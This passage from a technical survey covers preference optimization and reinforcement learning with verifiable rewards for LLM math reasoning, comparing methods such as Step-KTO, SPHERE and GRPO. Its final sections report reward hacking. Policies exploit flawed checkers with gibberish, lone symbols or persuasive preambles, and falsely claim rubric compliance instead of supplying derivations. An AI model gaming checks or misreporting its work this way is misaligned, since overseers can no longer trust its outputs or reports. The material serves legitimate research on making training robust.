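| Training | GSM8K | MATH | GaoKao2023 | OCWCourses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions | 77.7% | 56.9% | 43.1% | 27.5% |
| DPO on whole solutions | 78.9% | 57.1% | 45.4% | 28.3% |
| SVPO without the consistency term | 80.2% | 58.3% | 46.2% | 32.1% |
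| SVPO | 81.7% | 59.5% | 47.1% | 34.2% |

SVPO beat whole-solution DPO by 1.7 to 5.9 points. On the first three tests, removing the consistency term cut that advantage by about half, so not all of it came from comparing steps. The value model was even more useful after training, when using it to guide a search through possible next steps raised accuracy on MATH from 59.5% to as much as 67.2%.

Chen and colleagues also tested how well the policy's implied reward, β ln(π / π_ref), ranked pairs. It ranked the training pairs accurately but did poorly on new ones, whereas the separate value model was more stable. This is a reason for caution about using a DPO-trained policy to grade solutions. Like all labels based on completions, the values can also be wrong about individual steps.

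### Step labels without pairs

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Step-KTO*, dispensed with pairs. They built on KTO, a loss named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which treats outputs as gains or losses relative to a reference point. If u = ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) and z is the average shift of the policy from the reference model, the loss is

- for a correct solution: λ_D [1 − sigmoid(β(u − z))]
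- for an incorrect solution: λ_U [1 − sigmoid(β(z − u))]

The two λ values are weights. Step-KTO adds the same loss for every step, computed from the step's probability given the earlier ones. A program checks the final answer, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judges the steps.

KTO gives each solution its own loss, so lowering the likelihood of the correct one always raises the loss on it. This discourages the fall in likelihood but doesn't rule it out. In the example where the chosen solution falls by 5 and the rejected one by 18, setting both weights to 1 and z to 0 raises the loss on the correct solution from 0.50 to 0.62, but the loss on the rejected one drops from 0.50 to 0.14, so the total loss still falls.

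Lin and colleagues compared the methods on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of the MATH test set. The starting model, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, scored 53.4%.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions | 55.0% | 54.0% | 53.8% |
| Step-DPO | 56.8% | – | – |
| Iterative RPO (Pang and colleagues' method) | 58.2% | 57.2% | 55.4% |
| KTO | 56.2% | 59.4% | 60.6% |
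| Step-KTO | 59.4% | 63.6% | 63.2% |

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, Step-DPO did worse than training on whole-solution pairs with a likelihood term, so comparing individual steps is not necessarily better than comparing whole solutions. Iterative RPO lost most of its gain after the first round, unlike in the original experiment. Lin and colleagues used a different model and different problems. They also gave the likelihood term a weight of 0.2 instead of 1, which may have made it less effective at keeping the probability of correct solutions from falling.

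Step-KTO scored 2.6 points higher than KTO, a difference of 13 problems. Among solutions with correct answers, the share in which a model judge found a wrong step fell from 27.3% to 19.9% with Step-KTO and to 21.1% with KTO. KTO therefore achieved most of this reduction without any feedback on the steps.

### Later methods

Singh, Chakraborty and Nambi (2025), in *Self-Evolved Preference Optimization for Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in Small Language Models*, reduced the computation needed for tree search. Their method, SPHERE, samples five candidates for each step, scores them with a step reward model and keeps only the best and the worst. Following these to the end gives one strong and one weak solution. If both are wrong, the policy tries to correct them. If both are right, which happened in 68% of cases, a smaller model supplies a wrong solution. Ordinary DPO on the resulting pairs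 raised Qwen2.5-7B from 53.8% to 63.2% on MATH-500, compared with 62.2% without the correction stage.

SPHERE also gives evidence for using the policy's own solutions. The researchers trained one version of phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, on pairs from its own solutions and another on pairs from Qwen2.5-7B. The two versions scored about the same on MATH-500, but the one trained on phi-4's own pairs scored higher on AMC competition problems (54.2% against 47.0%) and on the olympiad test (30.3% against 27.9%). Phi-4 had scored 30.4% on the olympiad test before this training, so the Qwen pairs lowered its score and its own pairs left it almost unchanged.

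The absolute scores may be unreliable. GPT-4o scored only 72.3% on GSM8K in the same tests, although Pang and colleagues list 92.0% for the older GPT-4. The tests may have failed to recognise some correct answers, in which case some of the gain could come from better formatting.

*DIFFCOT* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses a limitation of Step-DPO, whose training examples always continue from correct steps even though a policy in use must also continue from its own mistakes. DiffCoT puts weaker steps into the recent history. The chosen continuation rewrites these steps and adds a good next one, while the rejected continuation keeps them unchanged and adds a poor one. On Qwen3-8B, DiffCoT raised accuracy on the hardest level of MATH from 4.9% to 14.9%, while Step-DPO reached 5.5%. On GSM8K, DiffCoT raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.5%, while Step-DPO lowered it to 86.4%.

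With DiffCoT, Llama3-8B's score on the easiest level of MATH fell from 43.3% to 39.3%. The starting score of 4.9% is also far below what Qwen3-8B can do. In Lai and colleagues' study of judges, a Qwen3-8B policy began at 67.6% on AIME 2025, a harder test. The DiffCoT result therefore shows an improvement in short step-by-step answers, which may not carry over to the long reasoning that current models use.

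Preferences can also come from running code. *Code Consistency Preference Optimization* (Tan, Mo and Zhang, 2026) proposes favouring solutions whose steps follow from one another and run successfully as code. It reports that Llama-3-8B improved from 21.4% to 38.4% on MATH, but another of its tables gives a starting score of 56.1% for a model of the same name. In the experiments as described, PairRM, a general preference model, selected the chosen and rejected responses without executing code. The main results also list the trained models as using code and the original models as not using it. The idea is reasonable because running code can catch many calculation errors, but these results do not establish how much it helps.

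### Gains on stronger models

The gains on MATH-500 were generally smaller for models that started with higher scores. The last column accounts for strong models having fewer errors left to remove.

| Model | Method | Before | After | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Step-KTO, three rounds | 53.4% | 63.2% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SPHERE | 53.8% | 63.2% | 20% |
| phi-4 | SPHERE, own pairs | 66.6% | 70.0% | 10% |
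| Llama-3.1-70B | Step-KTO, one round | 74.6% | 76.2% | 6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Step-KTO, one round | 75.8% | 79.6% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SPHERE, own pairs | 85.8% | 87.4% | 11% |

The larger Llama models were trained for only one round. One round had removed 13% of the 8-billion-parameter model's errors, so the decline is less steep than it first appears. But step labels accounted for only a small part of the gain. On Llama-3.3-70B, KTO and Iterative RPO each reached 78.6%, solving only five fewer problems than Step-KTO. For Llama-3.1-70B, ordinary fine-tuning before the preference training had helped much more, raising the score from 64.8% to 74.6%.

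Of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is the closest to a current reasoning model. It improved from 67.5% to 78.3% on the AMC problems, but gained only 1.6 points, or eight problems, on MATH-500. Di and colleagues' models, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, also gained little from DPO.

None of these experiments used a frontier model of 2026. MATH-500 could not show much improvement in such a model anyway, because OpenAI's o1 had already scored 94.8% on it by the time of Lin and colleagues' study. The fall in likelihood is the finding most likely to carry over to frontier models, because it follows from the loss and not from the size of the model. The gains from particular ways of building step-level pairs have much weaker support outside small and older models.

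### Cost compared with reinforcement learning

DPO needs less memory than PPO. As Chen and colleagues explain, PPO typically uses four models during training: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a value model. DPO needs only the policy and the reference, and SVPO adds a value model consisting of one extra layer. GRPO, which the next section covers, also has no separate value model, so DPO's memory advantage over GRPO is smaller.

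Some of the computation moves to preparing the pairs. Four rounds of Iterative RPO on GSM8K required about 900,000 sampled solutions. SVPO built up to ten search trees per question. Singh and colleagues describe their method as computationally intensive even after pruning. A developer can save computation by reusing a fixed set of pairs in several training runs, but not if each round needs new pairs.

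None of the studies of these methods compared them with online reinforcement learning, in which the policy generates new solutions throughout training. Chen and colleagues claim that SVPO needs much less compute than PPO, but they did not run PPO, and Lin and colleagues left online training for future work. Pang and colleagues cite Havrilla and colleagues, who found that repeated fine-tuning on correct solutions needed about as many samples as PPO but did not include DPO in that experiment.

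In the SPHERE results, Qwen2.5-7B-Math reached 75.2% on MATH-500 after DPO, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 85.8% without DPO. The second model had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model trained with reinforcement learning. This indirect comparison shows how valuable DeepSeek-R1's solutions were as training examples, but it cannot show which algorithm would do better with the same starting model, problems and computing budget.

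## Reinforcement learning with a correctness check as the reward

Online reinforcement learning does not need preference pairs collected in advance. The policy writes several solutions to a problem, a checker grades each one, and training updates the policy before it writes the next batch. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when the grade comes from an automatic correctness check, usually a comparison of the final answer with a reference. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) traces the term to the training recipe for the model Tülu 3 and credits its popularity to DeepSeek-R1, which combined such rewards with group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

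### One update with eight solutions

GRPO scores each solution relative to other solutions to the same problem. Suppose the policy writes eight solutions to the earlier counting problem, and two give the correct answer, 33.

1. The checker gives the two correct solutions a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0.
2. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433.
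3. Each solution's advantage is A = (reward − mean) / standard deviation. This is (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 for a correct solution and (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58 for an incorrect one.
4. The update makes the tokens of each correct solution more likely, with a weight of 1.73, and those of each incorrect solution less likely, with a weight of 0.58.

GRPO gives every token in a solution the same advantage. If a solution reaches the correct answer because a second error happens to cancel the effect of a false rule, GRPO reinforces the false rule as strongly as any sound step in that solution.

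Training often makes several updates from one batch, so GRPO clips each update to keep the policy from moving too far on old samples. A token stops contributing to the update once its probability has moved by more than a set fraction, often 20%, in the rewarded direction. Many versions also include the KL penalty from the first section.

| Correct solutions out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect |
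|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When all eight rewards are equal, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the policy update. (A small constant added to the standard deviation prevents division by zero.) If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance of such a group is p^8 + (1 − p)^8, which is under 1% at p = 50%, 10% at p = 25%, and 66% at p = 5% or 95%. Training mostly on very hard or very easy problems therefore uses most of the computation on groups that have no effect. DAPO, a later variant, filters out such groups.

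### How GRPO relates to DPO

With binary rewards, the GRPO update is a comparison between correct and incorrect solutions. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) gives a compact form for m correct and n incorrect solutions in a group of K, ignoring clipping:

update = (√(mn) / K) · [average of ∇ ln π over correct solutions − average of ∇ ln π over incorrect solutions]

In the example, √12 / 8 is again 0.433. The difference between the two averages equals the average difference over all 12 pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) also writes the GRPO objective as a sum over such pairs. DPO's update has the same contrast for a single pair, which is why Wu, Ma and colleagues describe GRPO as online DPO in *It Takes Two* (2025).

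However, DPO's weight depends on the policy's margin on the pair, while GRPO's depends on how many solutions in the group were correct. A fixed DPO dataset also goes out of date, whereas GRPO uses only recent samples. Training on recent samples lets the policy learn new ways to satisfy a faulty checker, which a later section covers.

GRPO can also use the size of a reward. Suppose three solutions receive rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0 for partial credit. Their advantages are +1.14, +0.16 and −1.30, so training slightly reinforces the middle solution. If the middle reward is 0.1 instead, its advantage becomes −0.59, and training discourages it. DPO would receive the same three preference pairs in both cases. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the overall scale, so rewards of 0 and 0.01 produce practically the same advantages as 0 and 1. GRPO recovers only part of the information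 that Zhao, Dai and Awasthi showed is missing from comparisons, because its advantages reflect the relative spacing of solutions to one problem but not whether one problem matters more than another.

If the model learns mainly from comparing solutions within a group, a group of two should be enough. The advantages are then +1 and −1 when exactly one solution is correct, and zero otherwise. Wu, Ma and colleagues compared groups of 2 and 16 on three models and two training sets. Groups of two kept 98.1% of the average performance of groups of 16, with an eighth of the samples and 21% of the training time. Training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH raised its MATH-500 score from 47.2% to 75.2% with groups of two and 75.9% with groups of 16.

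Some losses were larger than the average. When the same Qwen model was trained on a different set of problems, it scored 64.8% on AMC 2023 with groups of two and 69.7% with groups of 16. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 46.8% of AIME 2025 problems at least once in 32 attempts with groups of two, and 56.4% with groups of 16. Wu, Ma and colleagues argue that small groups explore hard problems just as well, but their proof assumes the same total number of samples, and in their experiments the small groups had far fewer.

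### Whether the reasoning improves

A right answer can rest on an unsound argument. RLVR clearly raises the share of right answers on many tests, but researchers disagree about whether it also improves the reasoning that produces them.

The dispute began with results on Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K sampled solutions has the right answer. Yue and colleagues found that models trained with RLVR beat their base models at K = 1, but that the base models overtook them as K grew. They concluded that the base models could already produce all the correct lines of reasoning, and that training only made those lines more likely to be sampled.

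Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that Pass@K gives credit for lucky answers. Luck matters a great deal at large K. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a sample only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. Suppose only one of the two right answers in the group of eight has sound reasoning. A random pair from the group has a 46% chance of containing at least one right answer, which is Pass@2, and a 25% chance of containing the one with sound reasoning, which is CoT-Pass@2.

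They also offer a theorem about why an answer reward should favour sound reasoning. Let v be the share of samples with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. In a large group with standard deviation σ, the expected advantages are

- for sound reasoning: (1 − v)(α − β) / σ
- for unsound reasoning: −v(α − β) / σ

Whenever α is greater than β, sound reasoning has a positive expected advantage and unsound reasoning has a negative one. In the hard problem from the section on labelling, v = 5%, β = 10% and sound reasoning always succeeds. The mean reward is 0.145 and σ is 0.352, so the expected advantage is +2.43 for sound reasoning and −0.13 for unsound reasoning. Most accepted solutions are still unsound at this point, but the policy should move towards sound reasoning because unsound reasoning usually fails.

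The theorem treats all unsound reasoning as one category with one success rate. If a rare shortcut in that category reaches the right answer 60% of the time, its expected advantage is (0.6 − 0.145) / 0.352, or about +1.3, so GRPO reinforces it while discouraging unsound reasoning on average. Wen, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that flawed habits can be reinforced when they happen to give right answers. GRPO also stops favouring sound reasoning once every sample in a group has the right answer, whatever the reasoning behind it.

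Their experiments partly support this. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR, and used an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to judge each chain of thought several times. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained model had a higher CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is stronger evidence because its problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and there was no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

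In the researchers' own reproduction of the training, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning began to rise within the first few steps and kept rising. After 180 steps, the policy answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, so rewarding correct answers could do little more to improve it on those questions, even though a substantial fraction of those solutions still contained flawed reasoning.

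The result depends heavily on the model judge. The researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand on difficult problems and reported results under lenient, majority and strict voting rules. Repeating the judgment reduces random errors, but not a preference for one style that all the judgments share. A chain must also be complete to count as correct, so a base model that gives a valid but abbreviated solution can lose credit for presentation. The evidence therefore suggests that training improved the written reasoning on AIME, but it doesn't establish how much of the gain is better mathematics.

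### Gains from random rewards

A reward that ignores correctness can sometimes improve a model's math score, which suggests that a correctness check may not help only by separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and assigned the rewards at random. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards reflected correct answers. Rewards with no relation to correctness, or a negative one, often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

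Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping. Random rewards raise a solution's probability as often as they lower it, so without clipping the changes would cancel on average. With a 20% limit, a token that starts at a probability of 10% stops being pushed up once it reaches 12%. A token that starts at 90% would have to reach 108%, which is impossible, so clipping limits only its decreases, which stop at 72%. Training can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math, for example, tends to write out solutions as program code without running it. The share of solutions that did so rose from 65% to over 90%, and on this account the habit helped the model reach right answers.

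Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offered a different explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, that the test problems were in the model's training data. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer to 53.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

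They then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic expressions that could not have been in its original training data. Correct rewards gave steady gains, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and reversed rewards quickly made the model worse. They conclude that the earlier gains came from memorised test problems rather than strong mathematical ability. The memorisation test is persuasive, but the experiment does not fully support this conclusion. Evaluating a long arithmetic expression is a different kind of task from solving a competition problem, so a habit that helps with one may be useless for the other.

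Some of the gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard formatting around a user's message, substantially lowered the Qwen base models' scores. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to its score without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models.

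Later work has not settled the matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training data were not contaminated because none of its datasets are among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, but that list may miss copies gathered from the web. The paper attributes the effect of random rewards with clipping mainly to changes in entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards on prompts made of random tokens, so there was no real problem to solve or remember during training. In OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, the results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also included instructions to solve a mathematics problem. This suggests that random rewards can bring out a skill the model already has, and not only in Qwen models.

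These explanations can all be true at once, since a model can recall some test problems, recover from a poor prompt and strengthen a useful habit in the same run. None of them makes the correctness check redundant. In Shao and colleagues' results, correct rewards produced a gain 7.7 points larger than random rewards did. A developer can measure this difference by repeating the training with random rewards, on problems newer than the model, and attributing only the extra gain from correct rewards to the check.

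### Looking for changes inside the model

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) looked for improved reasoning in a model's internal activity. The study used GSM8K to test 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, of OLMo-2-1B from RLVR training. Accuracy on the first attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of three problems out of 128.

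They planted an arithmetic error in solutions that the model had got right, such as adding 3 to one of the numbers. They then used a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, to tell the altered solutions from the originals. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random flawed example above a random sound one, where chance is 0.5. For the added-3 error, the score was between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, a range smaller than the margin of error. Scores for two other kinds of planted error were similarly flat.

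Another probe, trained to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones, reached 0.93 at the final answer but was near chance at the reasoning steps. Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changed which outputs the model tends to produce, but not how it represents reasoning errors.

That conclusion is narrower than the paper's title. The first checkpoint comes from step 200, so the study cannot detect anything that changed before then, and Wen, Liu and colleagues saw improvement on AIME within 20 steps of their own training. The study covers one small model, school arithmetic and a gain of 3.3 points. A probe shows only that information about an error is present, not that the model uses it. A model could learn to choose a sound method more often without changing how it represents a slip in addition. The probe results and the CoT-Pass@K results can both be right, because training may produce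 sound solutions more often by drawing on abilities the model already had.

### Adding rewards for the reasoning

A developer who wants better reasoning can reward the reasoning as well as the answer. In an early test of this, *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on MATH with PPO and added a learned score to the reward for a correct answer. Scores from an outcome reward model made almost no difference, presumably because they only estimate what the answer check already measures. Scores from a step reward model made accuracy worse.

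The policy had learned to add short, needless steps, because the reward was a sum:

total reward = α · (sum of step scores) + 1 if the answer is correct

The formula leaves out the KL penalty. With α = 0.1, a correct solution with five steps, each scored 0.95, receives a reward of 1.475. A wrong solution padded to 40 steps receives 1.6 even if each step scores only 0.4. In one reported example, a padded solution had a total of about 146.

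Gao and colleagues proposed two corrections, Clip and Delta. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step score and sets any positive result to zero, so an extra step can lower the total but never raise it. With a threshold of 0.9, the padded solution in the example would get a reward of −2 and the correct one would get 1. Delta rewards the difference between neighbouring step scores, so most of the terms cancel in the sum and the total stays bounded however many steps the policy writes. Both stabilised training on Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. These models are now old, but a policy can still inflate any reward that adds up positive step scores by writing more steps.

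Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, tried a step reward that needs no learned model. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO, using five solutions per problem. The step reward was the share of a solution's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They measured accuracy on all 1,319 test problems and reasoning validity on 45 of them.

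| Reward | Correct answers | Solutions with valid reasoning | Average deviation from reference length, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, prompted for a direct answer | 33.13% | 56% | 3.00 |
| Final answer only | 53.75% | 40% | 3.64 |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.30% | – | – |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.40% | – | – |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.10% | 60% | 3.49 |
| Steps only | 63.73% | 22% | 6.49 |

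The step reward alone gave the highest accuracy, 10 points above the answer reward. A plausible reason is that GRPO learns by comparing solutions within a group. If a weak policy solves a problem 10% of the time, all five answers are wrong in 59% of groups, and an answer reward then gives no training signal. Partial credit for steps can still separate the five solutions. The step reward also includes some reward for the answer itself, because the last calculation in a GSM8K reference solution usually gives the answer.

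In the published results, only 10 of the 45 solutions trained with the step reward had valid reasoning, compared with 18 for the answer reward, and the step-reward solutions deviated most from the reference length. This contradicts the abstract, according to which the step reward led to more valid reasoning and solutions closer to the reference length. A reward weighted 90% on steps and 10% on the answer gave the best balance, with valid reasoning in 27 solutions and accuracy only 2.6 points below the highest.

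The sample of 45 is small, and the results don't include the variation between training runs, so the dip at 10% steps may be chance. Matching against one reference solution can also penalise a valid alternative method, which matters more in advanced mathematics than in school arithmetic. The figure that Palandye and colleagues call CoT-Pass@1 is only the accuracy on final answers. Under Wen, Liu and colleagues' definition, which also requires valid reasoning, the model trained on steps alone could have scored no more than 22% on the 45 problems.

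## When the model learns to satisfy a faulty checker

Reinforcement learning makes the policy produce more of whatever the checker rewards. If the checker accepts some incorrect solutions, the policy can increase its reward by writing more of them. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the reward rises without an improvement in the quality it was meant to measure. The risk depends less on the checker's overall error rate than on whether its errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

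### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a checker rejects 20% of correct solutions and accepts 10% of incorrect ones, and nothing in a solution predicts which ones. A correct solution then earns 0.8 on average and an incorrect one 0.1, so training still favors correct solutions, but the signal is weaker. If the policy is right 25% of the time, a correct solution in a large GRPO group has an expected advantage of +1.18, compared with +1.73 under a perfect checker. The drop is larger on hard problems. At a success rate of 1%, the expected advantage falls from +9.95 to +2.24.

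Now suppose the checker also accepts one recognisable kind of wrong output 95% of the time. The average reward for this kind of output is 0.95, which is higher than for a correct solution. If it makes up 1% of what the starting model writes, the checker's overall false positive rate rises only from 10% to 11.1%, so a test on the starting model's outputs would barely reveal the flaw. The table applies the formula for the optimal policy from the first section, using the average reward for each kind of output.

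| Weight β on staying near the starting model | Average reward | Correct | Exploiting the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.28 | 25% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 85% | 15% |
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.02 | 0.95 | 1.4% | 98.6% |

Reward rises with each row of the table, while correctness rises and then falls sharply. A developer who chose a policy by reward alone would pick the one with the lowest correctness.

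An answer-matching program always gives the same verdict on the same output, so its errors are never random. They behave like random errors as long as the policy cannot find and reproduce a pattern in them. False negatives can also be systematic. If a program always rejects a certain notation, the policy learns to avoid it, which does little harm unless some problems need that notation.

### How accepted errors can take over

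*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses systematic errors in a fixed checker that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones. Let p be the share of responses the checker accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of all responses that are correct is then p(1 − q). If p rises from 70% to 80% while q rises from 30% to 45%, the reward increases but the share of correct responses falls from 49% to 44%.

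The reward depends only on p, so the movement of q depends on how the policy's parameters connect the different kinds of response. Write s_G, s_H and s_N for the gradients of the log-probabilities of correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. Under idealised training with exact gradients, q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term is never negative, and it grows with q. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to how common they are, so an increase in their frequency can lead to further increases. The first term can be positive or negative. It is positive when learning to write correct responses instead of rejected ones also pushes the policy towards accepted errors, which might happen if correct responses and accepted errors share a layout that rejected responses lack. When the policy has just one response of each kind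 and a separate parameter for each, the condition holds exactly when the accepted error is already more common than the correct response.

Moya and colleagues ran small simulations in which they varied the share of accepted responses that were wrong at the start. Correctness improved throughout when that share was 10%, improved and then declined when it was 30%, and declined from the beginning when it was 50%.

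They also trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a synthetic task rather than mathematics. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, but the checker tested only the last pair. Every prompt included a hint whose last pair was right but whose earlier pairs contained errors, so copying the hint passed the check. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, up from 69.5%, but 2.2% were correct, down from 30.5%. Earlier fine-tuning had taught the model to copy the hint some of the time, so the experiment shows how quickly training can amplify an exploit, but not how readily a model discovers one.

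Their other theoretical result is that no method using only the training record can guarantee detecting whether the responses a checker accepts are correct. The same checker could give identical verdicts in two cases, one where every accepted response is correct and one where half are wrong. The rewards, probabilities and gradients would then be identical too. To tell the cases apart reliably, the developer needs outside information about correctness, such as a human reading, a stronger checker or knowledge of what the task requires.

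### Answer checkers in mathematics

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested answer checkers on fixed solutions and then trained policies with them. They used GPT-4o to label 8,000 responses, after confirming that it agreed closely with two human annotators. Answer-matching programs almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected some correct ones. The study's headline rejection rate of 14% matches that of the simplest of its three programs, which mostly compares strings. The other two rejected 7% and 8% of correct answers on average.

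To recover these answers, the researchers had a language model re-examine whatever the program rejected. This model can only turn rejections into acceptances, so any errors it adds are false positives. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and no KL penalty on two collections of mathematics problems, DeepScaleR and Skywork-OR1. The table gives the average over six mathematics tests for the best checkpoint of each run.

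| Model that re-examined rejected answers | Share of wrongly rejected answers it recovered | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.0% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 49% | 57.3% | – |
| The same model, fine-tuned to check answers | 62% | 55.6% | 55.5% |
| general-verifier | 86% | 57.0% | 60.6% |

Fine-tuning improved the 1.5-billion-parameter checker on fixed solutions. It recovered more correct answers, and the share of accepted answers that were correct rose from 68% to 73%. During training, however, the policy learned to exploit the checker. At around iteration 450 on DeepScaleR, the training reward diverged sharply from GPT-4o's reward for the same policy. GPT-4o's reward later fell steeply, and test accuracy collapsed. The policy had started submitting a single symbol or long gibberish as its answer. The rewards also diverged at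 step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and at about step 200 on a general science collection. On the science collection, the final policy scored 35.9% on the science test GPQA-Diamond, compared with 41.4% for training with the program alone.

Huang and colleagues then tested the checkers directly with 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answer to 471 problems. Fine-tuning had made the small checker more vulnerable to five of the six kinds in the main results. Answers that open with text designed to sway the checker succeeded 35.0% of the time, up from 21.7%. Gibberish's success rate fell from 20.8% to 10.6%, yet gibberish became one of the two main exploits in training. A low average success rate offers little protection, because the policy needs to find only the versions that work.

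The version without fine-tuning accepted lone symbols 23.6% of the time, but the policy did not exploit it during training. Huang and colleagues suggest that the policy was too weak to find the flaw. The prompts may also have mattered, because the original checker was told to reject nonsensical answers, while the fine-tuned one was asked only whether the answers were equivalent. The experiment shows that a more accurate checker can be easier to exploit, but it does not establish that fine-tuning was the cause. General-verifier, also a fine-tuned model, improved the results on both collections.

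### Graders that follow a rubric

A task with no final answer to match needs another kind of reward. Developers often give a language model a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have the model decide which criteria a response meets. The studies in this part come from medicine, science and instruction following, so their rates may not carry over to mathematics.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models regraded the responses but played no part in training. At each checkpoint, the researchers identified the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, then counted those that all three panel models rejected.

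| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They credited a criterion when the response met only part of it, treated an unstated claim as stated, or accepted a statement on the right topic in place of the specific point required. A proof grader could presumably make the same errors, for example by crediting "proves the bound and shows that it is attained" when the proof does only the first.

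A stronger grader does not fix an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or other unwanted content. The strong grader still reduced the fall in overall quality on a seven-point scale, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

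The policy can also claim to have done work that it hasn't. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on answers from a teacher that could see the rubric and was told to maximise the score, then applied reinforcement learning. On science questions, the resulting policy increasingly described its answer as complete, factual and compliant with the rubric instead of supplying the derivation. By step 600, a keyword search flagged such claims in 75.2% of its responses. When the same judge regraded the flagged responses with instructions not to credit these claims, the policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. In another run, the researchers removed the teacher's instruction to maximise the score, and the policy learned to submit outlines that earned credit without the required content.

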